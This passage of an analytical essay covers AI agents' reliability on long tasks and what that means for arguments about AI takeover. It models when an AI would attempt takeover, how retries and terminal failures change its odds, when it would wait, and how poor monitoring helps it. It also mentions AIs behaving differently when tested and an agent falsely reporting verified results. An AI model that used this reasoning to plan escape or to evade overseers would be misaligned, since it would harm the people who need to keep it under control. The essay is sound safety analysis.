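If a task consists of many small parts and failing any of them ruins the whole, we would expect a constant hazard. Ord therefore took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent.

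In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed the data with a curve that lets the hazard change over time. For a task t times as long as the agent's 50 percent horizon, the curve gives

chance of success = 0.5^(tᵏ)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, at about 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for humans. The table gives the chances of success that follow from these values.

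| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than Ord had thought. As models improved, their hazard fell at every stage of a task, but k hardly changed. If a person and an agent had the same 50 percent horizon, the person would still do better on tasks much longer than that.

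The curve can't establish that agents recover from mistakes, because it comes from comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths. It doesn't show when an agent went wrong or whether it corrected the mistake. Suppose an agent never fails at half of the tasks in a set, and has a 50 percent chance of failing in each hour of the others. It will complete 75 percent of one-hour tasks, 62.5 percent of two-hour tasks and 56 percent of three-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall from 25 percent in the first hour to 17 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third, even though the agent never recovers from a mistake. Ord had described this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

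METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's success often depends much more on the task than on luck. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had been a coin toss, only about 3 percent of the tasks would have had the same result all six times. Running the same agent again would therefore rarely have helped with the tasks it always failed.

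Much less is known about how agents perform when they have to be very reliable. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but METR's predicts a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, Hamilton's curve with k at 0.6 gives a 99 percent horizon of about 37 seconds, while METR's gives about 12 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the lower figure but thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows the true figure. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

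Time horizons measured at a 50 percent success rate don't show which steps an agent can perform with 99 percent reliability. This gap in the evidence affects any plan in which many steps must all succeed.

### The newest time horizons

The 50 percent horizon has grown very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

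The exact figures are uncertain because long tasks are expensive to test. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

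Requiring higher reliability still shortens the time horizon a great deal. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026, which puts their horizon at about 12 hours for 50 percent reliability and about an hour and a half for 80 percent. If the models failed at a constant rate over the course of a task, the 80 percent horizon would be nearly four hours.

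Agents also do worse on work inside AI companies than these figures suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the companies' own data with horizons that forecasters projected from the models' scores on other tests. At 80 percent success, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from the projections rather than the agents. But METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found in its original research that agents did worse on messier tasks.

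A time horizon measures planning and execution together, so a longer horizon could come from improvement in either. Telling which one improved requires looking at how agents fail.

### Which errors end long tasks

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made execution trivial and left the planning to the model, nearly the opposite of the running-sum experiment. An agent had to answer questions by following links through a network of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Every link worked, no outcome depended on chance, and every network contained a path to the answer.

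One version of the agent chose whichever link looked best at each step. In tests with deliberate traps, which were attractive first moves that led away from the answer, it chose the trap 56 percent of the time. After its first error, it found the answer in only 5.4 percent of cases. Another version used the same model but simulated several moves ahead, judged where they led, made only the first move and then planned again. It chose the trap 18 percent of the time and found the answer after 29.7 percent of its first errors.

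Most of the benefit seems to have come from looking ahead. In a separate test on simulated household tasks, a standard agent succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Adding a search through possible futures raised this to 73.5 percent, even though the agent then committed to a whole plan. An agent that looked ahead but replanned after every action reached 77.8 percent. The models in these experiments, such as LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o, were old by 2026 and hadn't been trained to reason at length, so newer ones may need less help to look ahead.

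*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in more realistic settings. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 attempted more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks together. As tasks grew longer, success rates held up fairly well at first and then collapsed. Website tasks reached that point after only a small extension, and database tasks after a larger one. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40.

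Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that errors in planning and memory dominate failures on long tasks, and that larger models alone probably won't solve the problem. But their headline figure, 72.5 percent of failures, combines planning errors with misunderstood instructions, trouble with the environment and mistakes carried over from earlier steps, so it doesn't show how much is due to planning. Their category of planning errors is also broad. It includes an agent deleting a database backup before it has finished moving the data, which could equally be called a bad decision during execution.

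In a November study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems to find where each failure began. In 34 runs, the first fault occurred while an agent was carrying out an action, and in 24 it occurred while an agent was deciding what to do. In most of the others, it occurred when the agents received the task, interpreted a result or checked their work. Half of the faults in the larger of the study's two collections occurred within the first 18 percent of the run.

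Of the first faults, 42 percent were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information to make the right one, and another 26 percent were things the agent made up, such as a fact it had never looked up. Many of the faults that entered during execution were therefore failures of judgement rather than slips like those in the running sum, so their number doesn't clearly show that execution is the main problem.

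The most useful finding for judging whether an agent can adapt is that agents rarely acted on evidence of their mistakes. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained such evidence before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. One agent, for example, noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported that it had verified the gyms. When agents did respond to trouble, they usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the trouble returned in another form. None of their responses completely removed the original fault.

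That last result sounds worse than it is, because the study included only runs that failed. An agent that noticed and corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded, so its run would have been left out. The study can therefore show how recovery goes wrong but not how often. Its labels also came from a language model, and no group of people has yet checked them in detail. In 59 percent of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, Claude placed the first fault within one step of the mistake that human readers had called decisive.

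The findings of the 2026 studies conflict with the argument by Sinha and colleagues that people mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as planning. A step in the running sum requires no decisions, but most real steps do, such as which page to open or whether a result makes sense. Many researchers count these decisions as planning. Here they count as adaptive execution, because the agent makes them based on what it has just observed. By this definition, Wang, Wu and colleagues found a weakness in planning, since their agents could have worked out the whole path before moving. Many of the errors labeled as planning errors in the other two studies were failures to adapt.

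### The same model in a better harness

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, found that changing the software around a model can make a large difference to how well it does long tasks, so planning ability alone doesn't determine its performance. They divided the work among three copies of the same model. A manager keeps a record of the task and chooses the next piece of work, but can't see or operate the computer. An executor does that piece without the history of earlier rounds. An auditor then inspects the result but can't change anything. The manager may mark work as finished only when the auditor has confirmed it.

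With Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles, the success rate rose from 51.8 to 80.7 percent on WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks, and from 69.7 to 77.2 percent on a set of command-line tasks. The model was no more intelligent than before, so the original arrangement must have wasted some of its ability. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of desktop tasks, the success rate tripled but reached only 8.3 percent. An agent can learn from careful checking that a step has failed, but it still has to find a way to do that step.

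Weak execution therefore depends partly on how people set up an agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from its harness. Anyone who cites an agent's failures as evidence of what its model can't do should check whether a better harness would have prevented them. They should also ask who built the harness when they cite an agent's successes.

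### Learning an unfamiliar game

Most of these tasks resemble what models were trained on. Adaptive execution also includes responding to situations that no plan covered, which ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing. It is a set of small computer games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, while the best models scored under 1 percent.

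That result became obsolete within eight months, though until then critics of AI planning could reasonably have cited it as evidence that models don't learn as they go. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's November results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had already reported 99.9 percent for an earlier version. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79 percent on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

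GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores differ by 30 points even though the model is the same, which is another sign of how much the setup matters. Either score is strong evidence that current AI can work out unfamiliar rules by acting and observing. But the games make this easy, because they respond at once to every move, their rules stay the same, and a player loses little by trying something foolish. A person who changes a plan in the middle of a large project may wait months to find out whether the change was good.

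### Work that no program can score

Freelance work is closer to such a project. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time managed this on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

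This is extremely fast progress, and it makes it hard to argue that agents cannot carry out whole projects. But the best agent fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. GPT-6 Astra, which can finish some tasks that take a person a week, fell short on about four in five. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. These tests don't show whether an agent chose a poor approach or carried out a good one badly.

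METR's November update included some tasks that depend mostly on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

One likely reason is that companies improve models by rewarding them for success, which is easy in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer, but much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new direction for research. Agents face the same difficulty while they work. A failed test shows an agent that its program has a problem, but an agent following a bad research idea may get no such signal and has to recognise the problem from scattered evidence. The agents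 in the November study of failed runs often did not do this.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Whether the chasm is growing depends on how one measures it. Agents have moved much closer to professionals on the Remote Labor Index in a year, but they may have improved even faster at work with checkable answers. A forecast based only on mathematics and programming would probably overestimate how well an agent can tell that an open-ended plan is failing. But agents might learn to do this sooner than last year's freelance projects would suggest.

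## Applying the checks to arguments about AI takeover

Many arguments that a superintelligence would take over assume that it could do so almost without effort, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). In his reconstruction, the arguments in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence and in much of Yudkowsky's writing require AIs that can take over "very easily, with a very high probability of success", and by many different methods. He thinks the situation would be extremely scary if such AIs existed, and he suspects that many people who aren't worried about takeover don't believe AIs will become so capable.

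That premise already includes answers to most of the questions about execution. If takeover is easy, there is a short route to it, and if many methods would each very probably work, the AI has good backups and can carry them out. Anyone who doubts one of these things is doubting the premise, so the rest of the argument can't resolve that doubt.

### How the choice changes when takeover is hard

Carlsmith treats the AI as choosing between its best plan for takeover and its best alternative that doesn't involve takeover. The choice depends on how much it likes the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad a failed attempt would be. He assumes that the AI weighs these roughly by their expected value, which makes it possible to write the choice as a formula. Let A be the value of the alternative,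 L the value of trying and losing, and W the value of winning, after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about getting there. Takeover is the better choice if its probability of success is greater than

(A − L) ÷ (W − L)

Suppose a failed takeover is worth 0 to the AI and a successful one is worth 100. If not attempting takeover is worth 10, the AI should attempt it whenever the chance of success is above 10 percent. If not attempting it is worth 90, the chance must be above 90 percent.

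Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has done so. If a successful takeover is worth 100 to this AI, making a paperclip and being slightly less sure of it might be worth 99.9. Even a 1 percent risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip would then make takeover the worse choice, so the example works only if takeover has almost no downside.

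When success is nearly certain, an AI has reason to attempt a takeover even if it only slightly prefers winning to not trying, and its feelings about losing hardly matter. Having many routes to takeover also makes the AI's scruples less of an obstacle. An AI with an aversion to lying might find a route that it doesn't regard as lying. If only a few routes exist, the same aversion might block all of them, even if its developers instilled it imprecisely.

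An AI that knows it is bad at long projects will expect a takeover attempt to fail, so weak execution could protect people by deterring the AI from trying. This requires the AI to judge its own abilities accurately. Carlsmith assumes that it does, at least roughly, but an overconfident AI might try anyway.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how good the alternative to takeover would look to an AI. One argued that an AI could get much of what it wanted by working, trading and gaining power lawfully, whereas a war for control would use up a lot of resources and might fail. Another expected an AI to place almost no value on peaceful alternatives, because its values would barely overlap with ours. A third thought that the premise of easy takeover already accounted for the drawbacks the first reader described, and added that takeover need not be violent or even illegal. The first reader replied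 that an AI might be able to take over easily and still gain nothing by it. This seems right, because ease determines the chance of success, but the decision also depends on how much better winning is than the alternative. That difference depends on the AI's goals, and nobody knows what those would be.

Carlsmith's one requirement about execution is that the AI be coherent enough to carry out the plan it has chosen, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. An AI could meet this requirement and still fail to notice that its plan had stopped working. In his framework, that weakness lowers the probability of success, so two people who assign different probabilities may be disagreeing about backups, observation or repair.

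### One AI or several

The word "takeover" also covers situations in which the AIs need very different abilities. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes them using the concept of a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to take control from humanity by trying to. A single AI might have this advantage on its own. A group of AIs might have it together, if they were able to coordinate. Or several AIs might disempower humanity by each seeking power separately during the same period, which could be short or long.

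If a single AI can take over, only that AI has to decide to try, and the outcome depends on how well it plans and acts. A takeover by a group also requires that all its members want to take part and that they can organise it. If a takeover needed ten AIs and each had an independent 90 percent chance of joining, all ten would join 35 percent of the time. But copies of one model will often make the same decision, so their chances of joining shouldn't be treated as independent. Carlsmith adds, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), that even copies might not cooperate if each wanted power for itself.

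When AIs seek power separately, they have no common plan, so it matters much less whether plans survive failed steps. Even if each AI failed at most of what it tried, people would lose control if they couldn't reverse the successes as fast as new ones occurred. If one AI escapes human control, people may have dealt with it by the time a second escapes six months later, but they might not have if the second escapes within days. A war, a natural disaster, or the sight of another AI seeking power could give many AIs a reason to act at once.

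To refute an argument of this last kind, critics have to show that people would notice and correct the AIs' behaviour quickly enough. Showing that no plan is perfect wouldn't refute it, because the argument doesn't depend on the AIs being brilliant planners.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from gaining a decisive advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. He expects the other situations to be harder to avoid, because people will probably rely on some AIs to restrain others. Like many backups, human defences could then all fail from a single cause. If the AIs meant to stop a takeover came from the same training process as the AI attempting it, they might share the flaw that made that AI dangerous.

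How strong the rest of the world would be depends partly on how quickly AI improves. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast. But he points out that slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, and people would have used them to improve security and look for weaknesses in their safeguards. Competing projects would probably have AIs nearly as capable.

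### Retrying against an opponent

Carlsmith says in a footnote that whether an AI "can" take over is a question of probability, since any given attempt might succeed or fail. The consequences of failure are just as important. A *terminal failure* is one after which no further attempt is possible, for example because people have permanently shut the AI down.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, ends in terminal failure with probability d, and otherwise fails harmlessly, so that the AI can try again under the same conditions. Let P be its chance of eventually succeeding if it can make as many attempts as it likes. It either succeeds on the first attempt or fails harmlessly and is back where it started, so

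P = s + (1 − s − d)P

Solving for P gives

P = s ÷ (s + d)

If s is 0.1 and d is 0.05, the AI eventually succeeds 67 percent of the time, although nine attempts in ten fail. If d is 0.3, it succeeds only 25 percent of the time. Harmless failures don't affect these percentages because they only cause delay.

The formula shows why retries can make a weak plan strong and when they can't. When d is 0.3, the first attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and a second adds only 6 percentage points because the AI gets to make it only 60 percent of the time. All further attempts together add 9 points. A hundred backups therefore help little if the AI will probably lose the ability to act before it reaches the fifth. Launching them all at once might not help either, because people who discovered one might stop the rest.

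Defenders can gain as much from making the AI's failures terminal as from preventing its success. When s is 0.1, raising d from 0.05 to 0.3 lowers the AI's chance of eventually succeeding from 67 to 25 percent. If d stayed at 0.05, defenders would have to cut s to a sixth of its value to get the same result.

The formula leaves out learning, but an opponent who survives an attack usually learns from it. The table shows what happens if s starts at 0.1, d starts at 0.05, and each harmless failure changes one or both. Neither rises once their sum reaches 1.

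| What changes after each harmless failure | The AI's chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| Defenders double the chance that the next failure is terminal | 33% |
| Defenders halve the chance that the next attempt succeeds | 18% |
| Defenders do both | 17% |
| The AI learns instead, and doubles its chance of success | 86% |

Halving s works so well because later attempts soon have almost no chance of succeeding. Even if no failure were terminal, the AI would eventually succeed only about 19 percent of the time. But if the AI learns more from each failure than people do, retrying helps it more than the original formula implies.

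Learning from a failure requires defenders to notice it, understand it and act on it. One reader of *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recast Yudkowsky's argument as a problem in control theory, in which a project fails when it goes off course faster than anyone can correct it. The reader thought superintelligence would make this problem worse because an AI could act faster than people respond and could interfere with their attempts to correct it.

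Defenders may also wrongly conclude that they have fixed a problem. In another discussion, a commenter predicted that AI companies would respond to bad behaviour with fixes that reduced it without removing its cause, because they would need to keep using the model while researchers looked for something better. The remaining bad behaviour would then be harder to detect. In the terms of the table, s might stay the same while people believed that it had halved.

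### Does the AI have only one try too?

Yudkowsky argues that humanity has only one try at making superintelligence safe. If so, the AI might also have only one try at takeover, because people who survived a failed attempt would probably shut it down or retrain it.

A long comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* calls a try "first" to the extent that earlier tries differed from it in ways that matter, and "critical" if failure would be unacceptable. Launching astronauts in the eleventh copy of a spacecraft whose first ten copies worked is critical but hardly a first try. The commenter thinks building a safe superintelligence is both critical and a first try.

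An AI's attempt at takeover would also be a new project with a single try. No AI has taken over before, and one that tried and failed could lose everything. It couldn't rehearse against all of humanity, and the way people treat an AI they trust is poor evidence of how they would behave if they knew it had turned against them. Yudkowsky's objection to relying on safe tests of AIs therefore applies to the AI's preparations too. Anyone who thinks people usually fail at difficult new projects when they get only one try has some reason to expect an AI to fail at takeover.

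But one side can succeed at its only try while the other fails, as when Germany defeated France in 1940. Takeover might be easy for a superintelligence even if making a superintelligence safe is hard for people. The symmetry removes one argument for expecting the AI to win, but it doesn't show that the AI would lose.

The AI might also gain relevant experience before its first attempt. People will give capable AIs ordinary work such as running projects, negotiating and dealing with setbacks, and will correct them when they do it badly. An AI could become much better at adaptive execution this way without attempting anything forbidden. Carlsmith's example of people using this approach is the moon landing, which engineers got right by first working on similar enough problems with lower stakes.

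But practice also helps people, because they see the AI's mistakes. One researcher, discussing an AI that gradually moves from an intern's work to a manager's, thought it very unlikely that the AI would hide bad intentions perfectly at every stage while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expected to see failures of increasing size. People might explain these away and end up in a terrible position, but they would have missed many chances rather than one.

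The long comment on Yudkowsky's essay identifies a difference between rockets and AI that favours the AI. A rocket can't detect that it is being tested, but a capable AI may be able to, and it might behave differently when it thinks the situation is real. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of what it would do with real power, but it would still have the real skills it gained from ordinary work.

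The symmetry also fails when there is more than one AI. A failed attempt may be the last for the AI that made it, but other AIs may exist or come later. If ten AIs each make one attempt with an independent 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds, assuming people learn nothing from the failures. The commenter makes a similar calculation for humanity. If people face two critical tries and have an independent one-third chance of failing each, there is a 56 percent chance that they fail at least once.

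Each AI can therefore have only one try, while humanity has to survive many. This is bad for people, but it does little to help any particular AI, which may not care whether another AI succeeds if their goals differ. It would still have to consider its own single try when deciding whether to risk an attempt.

### Can the AI afford to wait?

If an AI expects to become more capable, it has a reason to put off any takeover attempt until it is almost sure to win. If every AI waited like this, people would see no failed attempts to learn from.

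But waiting is also dangerous for the AI. One essay suggests that further training might change its goals, or that its developers might replace it with a better model or abandon the project. Another AI with different goals might also take over first. An AI that wants its current goals to prevail would regard any of these as a terminal failure.

Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of success now and will have a 20 percent chance in a year. If there is a 30 percent risk that it loses its opportunity in the meantime, waiting gives it a 14 percent chance overall, so it should wait. If the risk is 60 percent, waiting gives it only 8 percent, and it does better by acting now. In general, waiting for a year pays if

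chance of keeping the opportunity × growth in the chance of success > 1

Here "growth" is the factor by which the chance of success rises, 2 in the example. The condition contains only that factor, so an AI whose chance will rise from 1 to 2 percent faces the same choice about timing. An AI that improves slowly and expects to be replaced soon might therefore act with a very low chance of success.

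An AI with a small chance of taking over would try only if the alternative were nearly worthless to it. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, an AI with a 1 percent chance of winning should try only if the alternative is worth less than 1. A reader of the essay objected that AIs have many other ways to pursue their goals, such as trading, asking for legal rights, or persuading people to share their aims. The writer agreed, and acknowledged that takeover looks much less attractive once success is no longer likely.

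Still, a single AI that judges badly could attempt a takeover too early. Another forum writer simulated a thousand AIs that each estimate how long they need to prepare. The estimates average 10 years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of two years. The most overconfident AI makes the first attempt, usually after about four years. The writer expects such attempts to fail and to warn people long before a well-prepared AI is ready.

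The simulation generously assumes that all thousand AIs want to take over and that their errors are independent. Since language models tend to make the same mistakes, the most overconfident AI might be much closer to the average than the simulation suggests. The number of AIs also matters, since with only three, the writer found a reasonable chance that the first attempt would come from a properly prepared AI.

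People also disagree about how sensibly the first dangerous AIs would choose when to attempt a takeover. One commenter saw no reason to expect them to be very rational, and thought some would act too early and others would wait too long. Another expected any AI with more than about a 5 percent chance of permanent success to be fairly rational. An early failure might also teach people less than they hoped. If an AI with a 10 percent chance of success tries and fails, people learn something about AIs in that position, but they still haven't tested their safeguards against one with a 95 percent chance.

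### An AI with remaining weaknesses

If AIs have reasons to act early, the first one with a realistic chance of takeover may be far from flawless. The essay on waiting suggests that it could be worse than people at many intellectual tasks and far better at others. To attempt takeover, it would need to recognise that takeover would serve its goals and be confident enough of succeeding. It might meet one of these conditions long before the other, and become very capable in some ways in the meantime. The essay therefore warns against safeguards that work only if the AI is barely good enough at everything.

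Current AI agents still do much worse at open-ended work than at work a computer can check. Takeover would be open-ended work against an active opponent, so if the first dangerous AI still had this weakness, it might fail when it most needed to change its plan.

This is a reason to hope that early attempts would fail, but it is weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Anyone who relies on this weakness has to explain why it would last as AIs improved. Carlsmith thinks the weaker AIs matter anyway, because people could use them to make later AIs safer. The weaker AIs' incentives will affect whether that work is trustworthy.

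Dependence on people is another possible weakness. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AIs could sustain themselves and keep increasing their numbers if every human died. Cotra thinks AIs are close to having this ability, perhaps nearly imminently, while Lee thinks they might never have it. Their discussion includes the limits of today's humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has written down.

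If Lee is right, an AI that took over would still need people to do essential work, and they could refuse or do it badly. Its plan would therefore contain steps that had to keep succeeding for as long as it ruled. This dependence would make control harder to maintain and give the AI a reason to keep people alive. But it wouldn't rule out takeover, which means lasting control and doesn't require that humans die or that the AI could manage without them. Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled.

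### What each side has to show

Critics are right that hardly any ambitious plan survives unless someone can respond to events. But this protects people only if the AI can't respond well itself, or if people notice its failures and act on them in time. The argument therefore depends on whether a short route to takeover exists and whether the AI adapts well, which gives four cases.

| Case | What someone who expects takeover must show | What someone who doubts it must show |
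|---|---|---|
| A short route exists and the AI adapts well | The route is real, and the AI would prefer it to the alternatives | The AI wouldn't choose it, or people would close the route in time |
| A short route exists but the AI adapts poorly | The few steps are very reliable, need no unplanned response, and have backups that won't fail together | At least one step needs a response that the AI can't give, or an early failure would be terminal |
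| No short route exists but the AI adapts well | The AI would survive its failures and recover faster than people respond | People would notice failures, learn from them and make further attempts harder |
| No short route exists and the AI adapts poorly | People would fail to correct even a clumsy AI, or many AIs would cause trouble at once | The AI really has this weakness, and people would act before it improved |

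Classic arguments mostly concern the first case, where evidence about execution matters least because the AI needs few steps and can fix any that fail. A sceptic could accept that such an AI would succeed if it tried, but still doubt that it would want to. People's safety would then depend mainly on the AI's goals, a position Carlsmith thinks they should try to avoid.

Planning has to replace adaptation completely only in the second case. The strong version of the claim about robust plans applies to this case, as do most of the objections to it. Anyone defending the claim has to explain why each step would work without an unplanned change of course. The AI's intelligence can't be the explanation, because the case assumes an AI that is intelligent but doesn't adapt well.

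A defender who answers that the AI would adapt is relying on the first case or the third. In the third, the AI's plan will certainly go wrong at some point, and the outcome depends on how quickly each side notices and responds. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and 30 percent of attempts would end in terminal failure if people noticed every failure. The AI then eventually succeeds 25 percent of the time. If people notice only one failure in six, the chance that an attempt ends in terminal failure, d, falls to 5 percent, and the AI eventually succeeds 67 percent of the time, even though its plans are no better. Better monitoring could therefore matter as much in this case as any limit on the AI's intelligence.

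The fourth case is the most reassuring, but also the most likely to change. Evidence from long tasks suggests that many agents have been in something like it. But agents have improved quickly at work that requires them to learn as they go, so a sceptic who relies on their clumsiness has to say how long it will last and what people will do in the meantime. And if many AIs acted separately, people might be unable to deal with all of them at once, even if each one was clumsy.
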